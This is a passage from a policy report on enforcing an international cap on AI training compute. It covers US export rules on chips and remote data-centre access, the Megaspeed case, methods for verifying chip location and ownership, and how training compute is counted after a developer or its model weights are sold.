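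Developers might restructure to obtain such rights. When Australia planned to require plain cigarette packets, Philip Morris placed its Australian business under a Hong Kong company and sued under Hong Kong's investment treaty with Australia. In 2015 the tribunal refused to hear the case because the company had restructured when the dispute was already foreseeable. A developer that moved its holding company years before any dispute would have a better chance of being heard, which is another reason to review reincorporations before they happen.

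The United States and China, the two states with the most developers, have no investment treaty with each other, so they face little risk of such claims from each other's investors. The risk is greater for a small party that hosts a foreign developer's data centre and has dozens of investment treaties in force. A single award could exceed what it spends on regulating AI in a decade, so its government might allow a doubtful sale to avoid a claim. If the other parties want it to block such sales, they could agree in advance to share the cost of any claims that result.

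## Controlling chips and data centres abroad by who uses them

A developer that has moved to non-party B still needs computers, and for a large run it will usually want American-designed chips. The state that supplies the technology therefore keeps some power over the developer, even when no owner, manager or office remains within its reach. The United States has gone furthest in using this power. Since 19 November 2026, its export rules have limited how much computing a foreign data centre may rent to certain customers without a licence. This is probably the closest rule in force to a compute limit that still applies when the user moves to another country.

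### How American law follows a chip abroad

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls chips even after their first shipment. BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for “Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items”* (2023) explains that an export leaves the United States, while a re-export goes from one foreign country to another. A "transfer (in-country)" is a change of user or use within one foreign country. A Malaysian company that bought a server lawfully may therefore need a licence to sell it to a buyer in Vietnam or to another company in Malaysia.

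An export control still applies when goods are sent through a third country. In 2021 and 2022 Applied Materials, a Californian maker of chip-making equipment, shipped machines to its Korean subsidiary for assembly and then on to a Chinese company on the Entity List. In February BIS (2026) announced a penalty of about $252 million, twice the value of the goods and the most the statute allows.

Many AI chips go from TSMC's plants in Taiwan to server factories and data centres elsewhere in Asia without entering the United States. The foreign direct product rule covers such chips. As Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* explains, the rule gives BIS jurisdiction over a product made wholly abroad, with no American parts, if it was made using American technology, software or equipment. Officials check how the product was made, then where or to whom it is going, because each version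 of the rule has its own list of goods and destinations.

Foreign companies have paid penalties for breaking this rule. Bosch, the German engineering group, sent about $72 million worth of foreign-made sensors and software to Huawei and its affiliates between 2020 and 2024. It reported itself, and in June 2026 it agreed to a penalty of $36 million, half the value of the goods. Like T-Mobile, though, Bosch has a large American business to protect.

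The AI chip version of the rule applies worldwide. BIS kept that scope in November 2026 so that chips built into foreign-made products would stay within its jurisdiction, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). The de minimis rule normally exempts foreign goods with a small share of American content from the controls, but a seller cannot rely on that exemption if it knows that a server will be put to a prohibited data centre use.

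### The headquarters rule of 2023

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced chips mainly by destination, so a Chinese group could open a subsidiary in Singapore and buy them there. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dealt with this by adding a test based on the buyer. From 17 November 2023 a seller needed a licence if the buyer or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. Katten counts 24 countries currently under embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. Below, "restricted countries" means these countries and Macau.

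BIS appears to leave "headquartered" to its ordinary meaning. The law firms that have summarised the November rule quote its definitions of aggregate computing power, linked data centres and recommender systems, but none quotes a definition of "headquartered". A seller would presumably look for the place where senior managers run the company, which raises the same difficulties of proof as a real-seat test. A treaty should define the term, perhaps by naming the evidence that counts and putting the burden of proof on the customer.

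The test's status was then uncertain for a year. The Biden administration's short-lived AI Diffusion Rule covered model weights, but it also set up a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips and moved the headquarters requirement for the most powerful chips to another section of the regulations. When the Trump administration abandoned the scheme, it cited burdens on industry and friction with trading partners in the scheme's second tier, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule*. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that exporters could not tell whether the older headquarters requirement had lapsed as well.

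The headquarters test still applied after the repeal of a neighbouring scheme, according to BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May 2026. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reported that nobody knew how many chips had gone to companies covered by the test between the repeal and the guidance. The guidance did not require data centres to stop using chips they had already received. Putting the headquarters test in a separate article would have prevented most of these problems, because the repeal could not then have cast doubt on it.

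### The November 2026 rule, step by step

The 2023 rule covered deliveries of chips. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the new interim final rule, adds a control on how data centres use the chips after delivery. This control applies in every foreign country. Separately, a shipment of several thousand Nvidia chips to a cloud company in Malaysia now needs a licence unless the company is American, as do such shipments to four other countries.

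The seller has to find out who will use the computing. A licence is necessary if the data centre provides, or will provide, access to chips whose total processing performance (TPP) ratings add up to more than 12 million, to or for companies with a restricted headquarters or ultimate parent. BIS reviews applications case by case. The control does not apply to computing used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that rank products for an online shop, provided the seller files a report.

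Dividing chips among several buildings does not avoid the limit if the buildings operate together. The definition of linked data centres, quoted in Steptoe's *BIS Targets Data Center Remote Access and Imposes Steeper Requirements on Foundries* (2026), covers sites whose networks let them "share resources, balance workloads, and replicate data as a unified whole". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) notes that the rule does not settle whether an operator must add together the capacity it rents to separate restricted customers. Two unrelated Chinese tenants with 400 H100s each would exceed the limit if their capacity were added together, but each would be well under it if counted separately.

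The words "to or for" extend the control to customers acting for someone else. BIS intends them to cover a customer from an unrestricted country that trains models for a restricted company, takes part in such training, or provides models to such a company. A compute agreement needs to cover the first two cases, which would include a front company in Singapore that trains on behalf of a laboratory in B. The third case is much wider and, read literally, could include a Japanese developer that sells a finished chatbot to a Chinese retailer, though such a sale has little to do with who exceeds a training limit.

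The chip seller must obtain information about the data centre's know-your-customer checks, including whether anyone from a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls the data centre's customers. If the data centre will not or cannot supply this, the seller is presumed under the rule to know of a prohibited use unless it resolves the doubt before shipping. BIS said it included ownership to stop companies avoiding the rule "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs" (quoted in an analysis in the National Law Review, 2026). BIS can also notify a company in writing that it needs a licence, whatever the company knew beforehand.

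The duties continue after delivery and fall on whoever possesses the chips, even an operator that had no part in importing them. BIS counts a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as a transfer, so the chips can need a new licence even if they don't move. According to another summary in the National Law Review (2026), a seller who ships without a licence must warn the recipient about this.

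Data centres that were already providing a "significant volume" of computing to restricted companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Applying is not enough. The rule doesn't define "significant volume", although A&O Shearman thinks it reasonable to assume that anything above 12 million TPP qualifies. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) notes that nobody yet knows what happens to an operator that applies in time and gets no reply. A treaty with a similar transition should specify whether an unanswered application counts as approved or refused, and should treat it as refused if the service could be training an oversized model.

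### What 12 million TPP amounts to

A chip's TPP is its operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of those operations. An H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is roughly 15,800. The limit therefore corresponds to 758 H100s, or 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s. With their servers and cooling, 758 H100s draw about one megawatt. BIS guidance of May 2025 had advised exporters to look closely at data centres above ten megawatts.

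No training run uses a chip's full speed. At 40 per cent, a fairly ordinary figure, the 758 chips together perform

758 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 ≈ 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second.

Dividing a threshold by this rate gives the time a customer at the limit would need to reach it.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Where the figure comes from | Time on 758 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² | Joint US–Chinese approval under the MIRI draft | 9 hours |
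| 10²⁴ | Miotti's proposed ban | 39 days |
| 4 × 10²⁴ | Approximate training compute of DeepSeek-R1 | 5 months |
| 10²⁵ | Systemic-risk threshold in the EU's AI Act | 13 months |
| 10²⁶ | California's definition of a frontier developer | Over 10 years |

The American limit would therefore support a treaty threshold of 10²⁶ reasonably well, but would do almost nothing for one of 10²⁴. To stop a customer reaching 10²⁴ operations within a year, the limit would have to fall to about 80 H100s, or 1.3 million TPP, and even that assumes 16-bit arithmetic. An H100 can do twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers, but its TPP stays the same because the bit length has halved. Under a treaty that counted raw operations, as the MIRI draft sometimes does, the 39 days could shrink to fewer than 20.

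A limit on TPP doesn't match a compute threshold because TPP measures a rate, whereas the threshold is a total. A customer can stay under any rate limit and still pass the total by computing for long enough. It can also rent from several operators at once. Four unconnected data centres could each provide 700 H100s to the same Chinese developer without exceeding the limit. Together they would perform 10²⁴ operations in ten or eleven days, although splitting a single run across four sites would slow it down.

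Lowering the limit to 80 chips would cover many universities, banks and drug companies. It seems better to keep the capacity limit as a first screen and add a limit on use over time. At 40 per cent utilisation, 10²⁴ operations take about 700,000 H100-hours. Cloud companies generally bill by the hour, so they already have a record of each customer's chip-hours. An agreement could require them to report any corporate group that uses more than, say, 100,000 H100-hours in twelve months, and have one office add up the reports from different operators.

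### When a restricted group buys an existing customer

Suppose a robotics company headquartered in Singapore lawfully rents 2,000 H100s in a Malaysian data centre, and a group from Shenzhen buys the company in March 2027. The tenant, its staff and its chips stay where they were, but its ultimate parent is now in a restricted country. On the most natural reading, the operator needs a licence from the day the sale closes, because the data centre then starts to provide restricted access. The 90-day period wouldn't cover this case, because it applies only to services that existed before the rule was published. Without a licence, the operator would have to cut the tenant to 757 chips or disconnect it.

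An operator can easily miss such a sale. Katten advises data centres to write audit, suspension and termination rights into their contracts, and to track the computing allocated to each customer group across linked sites. It would be sensible for contracts to also require tenants to announce a change of ownership in advance. Where a compute agreement requires a regulator to be notified of the sale, the regulator could tell the data centre, which may be the only party able to stop a training run within minutes.

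The headquarters test is harder to apply to partial purchases. If the Shenzhen group bought 30 per cent of the shares and a right to appoint most directors, the data centre's checks should reveal it, because they cover control as well as ownership. The licence requirement still depends on who the "ultimate parent" is. Holland & Knight reads the note on customer checks as widening that term to include control, but the firm infers this from a duty to gather information. The Affiliates Rule sets a 50 per cent threshold, whereas the headquarters test gives sellers no comparable number.

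Companies that leave the restricted category matter just as much for a compute agreement. A Chinese start-up could move its managers to Singapore, bring in new owners and stop being a restricted customer, much as Manus tried to become a Singaporean company. Drafters could keep the restrictions on such a company for two years after these changes, unless a regulator has confirmed that the old owners and managers no longer direct its training.

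### Whether renting was already unlawful

Until November 2026, many cloud companies believed they could rent chips to Chinese customers as long as the chips stayed outside China. BIS had advised that the export regulations do not cover providing computing capacity, because the provider ships no commodity, software or technology to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes this advice and notes that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give the agency power over cloud services. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026 (Li, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*), but it has not become law.

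BIS now considers part of this business to have been unlawful since 2023. The headquarters rule required a licence for chips "for an entity" from a restricted country. In the preamble to the November rule, BIS reads these words to cover chips that such a company bought through others, and chips in a data centre where it is the only remote user or uses more than half of the computing. BIS says companies that broke the requirement "should submit a voluntary self disclosure". The National Law Review's analyst describes this as a retroactive prohibition, and a surprising one for much of South-East Asia.

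BIS's case is strongest where an operator ordered a cluster specifically for one Chinese tenant, because those chips can reasonably be described as being for the tenant. But a reader of the 2023 wording could hardly have guessed that the threshold was half of a data centre's computing. The earlier cloud advice supported the opposite reading, and seeking a new statute raises the question of why BIS needed one. WilmerHale doubts that BIS has authority for every part of the new rule, and a data centre facing a large penalty would have good reason to challenge that authority in court.

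The 2023 control and the new one cover different cases. If a Chinese company rents all of a 100-chip data centre, it is far below the new limit of 12 million TPP but is the exclusive user, so only the 2023 control applies. If it rents 1,000 of a data centre's 10,000 H100s, it uses far less than half the chips but exceeds the new limit. A compute agreement should copy the new approach, because the danger of a training run depends on its size, not on its share of the data centre. The agreement should also mention renting explicitly and set a starting date, so that neither depends on how a preposition is interpreted.

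### The allegations against Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out AI chips, is the best-known test of these controls. ServerNews' *Bridge Data Centres выгнала из своих ЦОД сингапурское ИИ-неооблако Megaspeed*, a Russian report drawing on Bloomberg, says Megaspeed separated from a Chinese gaming company in 2023 and that American investigators have looked into its ownership. The company is accused of diverting Nvidia chips into China, which would break US export law regardless of how the dispute over renting is resolved. Hindustan Times' *DayOne ends Megaspeed unit contracts as Nvidia chip-smuggling probe deepens* lists it among the firms in the region that gave Chinese customers remote access to advanced chips.

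Megaspeed has denied trafficking in chips or renting capacity to Chinese entities. It says American and Malaysian authorities and Nvidia have inspected it repeatedly. The allegations remain unproven, but in November 2026 the United States put Megaspeed and several of its units on the Entity List, an administrative decision that doesn't require a conviction.

Landlords and lenders reacted faster than any court could. Bridge Data Centres, owned by the American investment firm Bain Capital, removed Megaspeed from its Malaysian site in February and gave the 68 megawatts Megaspeed had reserved to a Los Angeles company. American banks that had financed the site tightened their loan terms. After the listing, another landlord, DayOne, told its lenders that it would end its contracts with Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian unit, within 90 days. DayOne was hoping to sell shares in the United States,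 and investors wanted it to cut the connection.

Malaysia joined in without a treaty. Its investment agency will advise data centres not to host or serve the seven listed entities, according to *DayOne Reportedly Cut Ties With Speedmatrix*, on the Malaysian site Lowyat.NET. Malaysia has an incentive to cooperate because BIS has threatened import restrictions and tighter chip licensing for countries that tolerate evasion. However, all of this came after American officials had voiced suspicion. The November rule relies on landlords' own routine checks, but press accounts do not credit any landlord with discovering a problem through them.

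### Where the control stops

The foreign direct product rule applies only if American technology was used somewhere in designing or making the chip. A developer in B that trains on Chinese chips, made in China with Chinese tools, has no obligations to BIS. The November rule makes it harder for Chinese designers to have advanced chips made at foundries abroad, and it may encourage them to build that capacity at home.

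The National Law Review's analyst concludes that the rule doesn't cover computing rented inside the United States, because chips installed there have not been exported. A Chinese company could in principle rent 10,000 chips in Virginia but would need a licence to rent 1,000 in Johor. A party to a compute agreement would therefore have to cover its own data centres through domestic law.

These controls also depend on honest customer data. The presumption of knowledge works well against customers who withhold information, but it does little about a well-prepared lie. A broker can present a Singaporean director, a plausible business plan and an ownership chart that raises no concerns, and the data centre will have satisfied its duty to ask. Technical tracing has to provide other evidence, such as how the chips are used or where they are.

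The last weakness is political, since a single government wrote the rule and could suspend it, as it did the Affiliates Rule. WilmerHale infers a split inside the administration from the announcement that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the text. Policy on direct sales has already loosened. Since January 2026 BIS has been willing to consider sales of Nvidia's H200, which has the same TPP as the H100, to approved buyers in China itself. Such a buyer must screen its users to prevent unauthorised remote access, according to the Federal Register, but with a licence it could have thousands of these chips in Beijing. That may be defensible as trade and security policy, but it would make no sense under a compute cap, which has to limit the total computing available for a run wherever it takes place.

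### If several parties adopted the rule together

A joint version would need a different list of restricted customers. The American list covers embargoed countries, so it restricts a Chinese developer but not a larger American one. Parties to a compute agreement could instead restrict any customer group that lacks a permit from a party, whatever its nationality, and impose stricter checks on groups whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in a non-party state.

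Joint adoption would also give the control a firmer legal basis. If Malaysia were a party, it could regulate and inspect data centres in Johor because they are on its territory, without relying on a disputed theory about the origin of technology. The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea could impose the same conditions on the lithography machines, chips and memory that they supply. A developer would then gain less if one government relaxed its conditions, since a cluster might still need equipment from three others.

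Shared records would help regulators detect a company that splits its computing among several operators. Four regulators that each saw 700 chips could send their figures to a common office, which would find that the four tenants had one parent. Companies would resist, because the records could show rivals how much they are training and when. The office might hold only the parent's identity and the chip-hours used, and ask for more once a corporate group came near the threshold.

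The parties would also need a rule about refusals. If one party denied a licence and another granted it, the customer would move to the party that granted it. Members of the Australia Group, which coordinates controls on chemical and biological materials, agree to consult any member that has refused a sale before approving that sale themselves. A compute agreement would need a firmer rule, such as making each refusal binding on all parties for a year, with a quick appeal to a joint panel. That would give each party a temporary veto over the others' exports, which governments with large cloud industries would dislike.

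China's position would matter most. An arrangement among the United States and its allies would be easier to reach, but it would not cover Chinese chips, and China would have a strong incentive to supply customers that its members refused. If China joined, its regulators could apply the same conditions to Huawei's chips that BIS applies to Nvidia's. The United States would then have to stop treating a Chinese headquarters as grounds for restriction under the agreement. It would probably want to keep its separate military controls, which China would regard as a continuation of the same policy.

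## Tracing training compute to the developer behind it

Customer checks depend on what customers disclose, so a regulator also needs evidence from the hardware. To attribute a training run to a developer, it must find out where the chips are, who owns them, who is using them and what they are computing. The chips, their owner and their users may be in different countries. For example, a leasing company in Singapore might own chips in a Malaysian data centre and rent them to a Japanese robotics firm, which trains a model for a customer in state B. Sensors would not detect a change in the robotics firm's ownership.

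The table separates the tools that a regulator could use in December 2026 from those that still need development.

| Question | Usable now | Still in development |
|---|---|---|
| Where are the chips? | Registers, inspections, satellite images, signal-delay checks on cooperative owners | Delay checks that withstand a hostile owner |
| Who owns them? | Sales records, customs records, company registers | A verified record of each chip from factory to destruction |
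| Who is using them? | Cloud contracts, bills and access logs | A shared count across cloud companies |
| What are they computing? | Operators' logs, interviews, whistleblowers | Re-running workloads, network taps, power sensors, tamper-resistant chips |

### Locating declared chips

The simplest tool is a register backed by inspections. Under the MIRI draft, each state's register would give the location, type, quantity and serial numbers of the chips in every cluster above the size limit, and describe the network that connects them. A state would announce any transfer of AI chips 14 days ahead and wait for the treaty's technical body to approve it. Broken and surplus chips would count as working ones until that body had certified their destruction, so a state could not explain missing chips by claiming to have scrapped them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*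 (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), an earlier MIRI study, concludes that inspections could start immediately wherever governments admit inspectors, who would count the chips and install cameras to show that none left the building.

A chip can also help to prove its own location. Each advanced AI chip holds a unique cryptographic key, which lets it sign messages in a way that other devices can't forge. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes how a trusted "landmark" server in a known place sends the chip an empty message and times the signed reply. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond, so if the round trip takes one millisecond or less, the chip is at most about 100 km away.

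Suppose a register lists a chip as being in Johor and the landmark server is in Singapore. If the server receives the chip's reply two milliseconds after sending a message, the chip is within 200 km. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, would need at least 26 milliseconds to reply over fibre. A slow reply is much weaker evidence of where the chip is, because congestion can also delay a reply from a nearby chip.

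The verifier has to tolerate some slow replies from honest owners. According to *5G CATS* (2026), each millisecond of tolerance leaves room for about 100 km of hidden fibre. In *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026), delay measurements on a rented cloud chip ruled out 9 of 11 false data-centre locations and were consistent with the true one. Such checks seem better at excluding countries than at identifying a building. They also depend on the chip's key staying secret, because anyone who extracted it could make another device answer in the chip's place. Scher and Thiergart regard this as the main security problem.

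Some owners will not want to reveal where their chips are. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a secure device that could prove a chip was inside a permitted area without giving its exact position.

Nvidia has built delay measurement into its Fleet Intelligence product. It first planned to offer location checks as an optional update, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that on 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced it would make the checks mandatory for "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in AI) outside the United States. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* adds that Nvidia will also check customers' sites after delivery and that the tool covers more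 than 100,000 chips. That is a small share of the roughly 20 million AI chips in the world.

This requirement is Nvidia's own policy, which it could change. The Chip Security Act, which would require American chipmakers to track their products, was still a bill in early December, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. Chipmakers could comply through site inspections, sworn statements or signals from the chip, but the bill would not let anyone switch off a diverted chip, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). China's cybersecurity regulator has asked Nvidia whether location features could serve as backdoors. A treaty that included China would probably need a tracking design that both governments could examine.

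### Searching for undeclared sites

Registers and delay checks cover only declared chips. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide enforcing a compute treaty into three tasks: stopping violations at monitored sites, bringing newly made chips into those sites, and finding existing hidden chips. They conclude that finding hidden chips becomes impractical first as the threshold falls.

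Cooling equipment distinguishes a data centre most clearly from other buildings. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents gives off about 10 megawatts of heat and needs cooling towers or large water chillers, but can fit into 2,000 square metres. Only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so one on such a small building is unusual. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket. The table shows these features and the time each site would need to reach two thresholds, assuming 16-bit arithmetic and 40 per cent utilisation.

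| H100-equivalents | What is visible from outside | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | A very large site with a power supply to match | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 10,000 | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant | 3 days | 10 months |
| 1,000 | Ordinary air-cooled chillers | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100 | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 10 months | 80 years |

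Satellite searches could therefore help enforce a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP much better than one of 10²⁴. A site small enough to pass for a supermarket would need eight years to exceed the higher cap, but only a month to exceed the lower one.

Electricity records provide separate evidence, because a data centre draws power steadily day and night while most commercial buildings do not. But cryptocurrency mines, smelters and paper mills also run around the clock, and US officials have identified 137 large cryptocurrency mines in their country alone. A power company would also have to share its records, and a site with its own generators would not appear in them.

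Chip counts help show how much computing power could be hidden. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them, but the large facilities it has identified house only 15 per cent of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving around a million unaccounted for. They consider sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents mostly detectable if nobody is hiding them, but they cannot rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000.

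The 10,000 figure is uncertain because it comes from a single image classifier, which found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every one below. Intelligence agencies may do better. The study also leaves out consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors, assumes governments carry out the measures properly, and does not examine how the United States and China would check each other. Scher and Thiergart would rely mainly on tracking chips from the factory, partly because hidden buildings are hard to find.

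### Establishing who owns and who uses the chips

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes that inspectors check the location and owner of randomly chosen chips throughout the chips' lives. A small sample can be enough to detect diversion. If a state had diverted 2 per cent of its registered chips, an inspector who asked to see 200 at random would have about a 98 per cent chance of finding at least one missing (1 − 0.98²⁰⁰). This calculation doesn't cover chips that were never registered.

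The register should record each buyer's owners at the time of sale, because a record of the first buyer alone is not enough to establish ownership. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* quotes the researcher Erich Grunewald on how smuggling usually works. A shell company or distributor imports chips legally into a country such as Malaysia, relabels them and ships them to China, sometimes 10,000 at a time. The shell company then disappears. An investigator who later finds one of those chips needs to know who owned the shell company, but there may be nobody left to ask.

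Cloud companies hold the best evidence of use. Their allocation records show which account had which machines and for how long, and their contracts and bills show who signed and who paid. These records identify the direct customer, who may be training a model for somebody else, so an inspector would also need to know who supplied the code and who received the finished weights.

If a training run breaks the cap, the cloud company and its customer may blame each other. Baker and colleagues suggest using reporting duties to settle who is responsible. A cloud company can reasonably be expected to notice a violation on its own machines before an international inspector does, so its failure to report one would suggest complicity. The same presumption could apply to the government of the country where the machines are. This presumption seems fair when a run occupies thousands of chips for months,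 but less so when a customer rents a few hundred chips from each of several companies.

### Verifying what the chips compute

Baker and colleagues break verification into four claims: that the declared runs happened as described, that they complied with the rules, that the declared clusters did nothing else of importance, and that no large undeclared clusters exist. A developer that wants to cheat will do so on whichever claim is hardest to check, so strong evidence for three claims cannot make up for weak evidence on the fourth.

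Compute accounting addresses the claim that declared clusters did nothing else. Suppose a data centre has 5,000 H100s. Over 30 days they provide 3.6 million chip-hours, and the operator can document 3.4 million. At 40 per cent utilisation, the missing 200,000 hours could have supplied

200,000 × 3,600 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 ≈ 2.8 × 10²³ operations.

That amount is negligible under a cap of 10²⁶ but more than a quarter of a cap of 10²⁴, so lower caps require more precise accounting.

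The operator's accounts could still be false. To test them, inspectors could repeat random segments of a declared run on a computer that both sides trust. If the declaration is accurate, repeating the training from one saved version of the model should produce approximately the next saved version. Inspectors could also attach network taps to sample the data passing between chips, or use sensors to check whether the chips' power use matches what the declared work should need. Security features inside each chip could sign a record of what it had run.

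Few of these methods are ready. Baker and colleagues reviewed the literature, interviewed 18 experts and found plausible answers to every problem they identified. But they expect that determined states could get around the technical methods until research makes substantial progress. Researchers have repeatedly broken the security features of leading chips, and Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's. Replacing 4 million insecure H100s would cost about $120 billion. External taps and sensors avoid that expense, but precise monitoring might require one for every chip.

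Methods that rely on people, such as whistleblowing and interviews, are available sooner. OpenAI's GPT-4 paper lists 287 contributors and Google's Gemini paper lists 1,254, any of whom might report a violation or contradict a colleague in an interview. These methods will become less effective as AI systems do more of the work. The sale of a developer is a good time for interviews, because departing employees know about past training runs and have less reason to protect the company.

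### Joining technical and ownership records

Even perfect verification of a training run would not identify the ultimate parent of the company behind it. Baker and colleagues note that their methods do not necessarily cover rules on ownership structures. The regulator has to link the run to the parent itself. It would use a chip's serial number to find the site and operator, then identify the customer from the operator's allocation records. Finally, it would trace the customer's owners and controllers using the documents required for an ownership and control test.

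Every ownership entry needs a start date and an end date. Suppose a tenant's training run lasts from 1 February to 31 March, and a group from country B buys the tenant on 1 March. A regulator that consults only the current ownership record in April will attribute the whole run to the new owner, and one that relies on the customer check from January will miss the new owner. The regulator should keep the old entry when it adds the new one, and attribute the chip-hours used before the sale to the old owner and the rest to the new one.

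Companies also change their names, so the records need a common identifier. Financial regulators already use the Legal Entity Identifier, a 20-character code. Its public database can show which parent company includes another company in its accounts. A compute agreement could require the code in chip registers and cloud contracts. The regulator would still have to add its own findings about control.

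When a developer changes hands, an inspector would need a record like this one.

| Subject | What to record | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Identifier, owners and controllers before and after, and the time of transfer | Sale documents and the regulator's finding on control |
| Chips | Serial numbers, sites and operators, including rented capacity | Counts on site, delay checks and cloud contracts |
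| Training runs | Dates, chip-hours, number format and total operations, including unfinished runs | Operators' logs and repeated segments |
| Models | A digital fingerprint of the weights, the model each was built from, and compute to date | Saved versions and training logs |
| Copies | Every company and site that holds usable weights | Access logs, signed statements and interviews |
| People | Everyone able to start a run or copy weights | Account permissions and interviews |

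A digital fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file. Identical copies of a model have the same fingerprint, but changing a single weight changes it. A fingerprint can therefore prove that a buyer received a particular model, but not that a later model descends from it. To establish descent, the inspector needs the training logs and saved versions, and should secure them before the sale closes. For each entry, the inspector should also note whether anyone verified it or the developer only declared it.

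An inspector can do a rough check on a declared total even without the logs. For the usual kind of language model, training compute is approximately

6 × parameters used per token × tokens of training data,

where a token is a word or part of a word. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The MIRI draft puts it at 3 × 10²⁴. The formula is less useful for reinforcement learning, in which a model may generate a great deal of text for each update.

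### Counting compute after a sale

Consider a hypothetical cap of 10²⁶ FLOP. A developer in state A, a party to the agreement, trains a model with 6 × 10²⁵. It sells the weights to a company in non-party B, which trains the model further with 5 × 10²⁵. Neither company has used 10²⁶, but the finished model has had

6 × 10²⁵ + 5 × 10²⁵ = 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations.

Whether this exceeds the cap depends on what the rule counts. In the table's second case, the buyer acquires the whole developer, keeps it as a subsidiary and does the further training itself.

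| Compute counted by | Buyer acquires only the weights | Buyer acquires the whole developer |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Below the cap: 6 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ | Below the cap: 6 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ |
| Corporate group | Below the cap: the groups are separate | Above the cap: 1.1 × 10²⁶, if past runs count |
| Model history | Above the cap: 1.1 × 10²⁶ | Above the cap: 1.1 × 10²⁶ |

Counting compute by company is the easiest method to administer, but it is also the easiest to evade, because a developer can put each stage of training in a different subsidiary. Counting by group prevents this but doesn't address the sale of weights. It can also penalise harmless work. A group that trained three unrelated models with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP each would exceed the limit with a total of 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, although each model used less than half the permitted amount.

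Model history is the best basis for a cap because it follows the model, which is what may become dangerous. It needs a rule for models that share an ancestor. If the developer sold its 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP model to three companies and each added 3 × 10²⁵, each new model would have a history of 9 × 10²⁵ and stay below the cap. If someone later combined two of them, the shared 6 × 10²⁵ should count once and each addition separately, for a total of 1.2 × 10²⁶.

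Group totals are still useful as a warning. The regulator could open an inquiry based on a group's chip-hours, then use the model's history to decide whether the developer broke the cap.

Some existing rules partly follow this approach. Under California's SB 53, the compute that determines whether a model is a frontier model includes the original run, later fine-tuning and other material changes. Guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025 generally treat a company that modifies someone else's model as a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original compute. The buyer in the example exceeded that threshold, using 83 per cent. Neither rule caps training, but both count compute used after the first run.

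A has no power over a buyer in B, however compute is counted, but it can calculate before the sale that the buyer would need only another 4 × 10²⁵ operations to reach the cap, two-thirds of what the seller used. That is a reason to refuse the sale, or to demand an undertaking and a deposit. If the original developer had used only 10²⁴ operations, the sale would save the buyer just 1 per cent of the permitted compute, and A would have less reason to intervene.

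### The MIRI draft's thresholds and chip limit

The MIRI draft sets much lower thresholds, banning training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitoring those above 10²². Scher and colleagues set the ban slightly below the scale of leading models from August 2025 because nobody can reliably predict a larger model's abilities before training it. Before a monitored run, the state must submit the code, the data and a compute estimate. The developer may use only approved techniques, and the treaty's technical body can pause the run if the model shows worrying abilities.

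A separate cap of 10²³ applies to further training of an existing model. It is meant mainly for models that already exceed the ban's limit and whose weights are public. It would also cover a sale like the one above, and applying it would not require knowing the model's history. If every number in the example were a hundred times smaller, the buyer's addition would be 5 × 10²³, five times the permitted amount. But both caps apply to a "training run", and the draft does not say whether successive runs on the same model are counted together. Adding a sentence that requires parties to total them would settle this.

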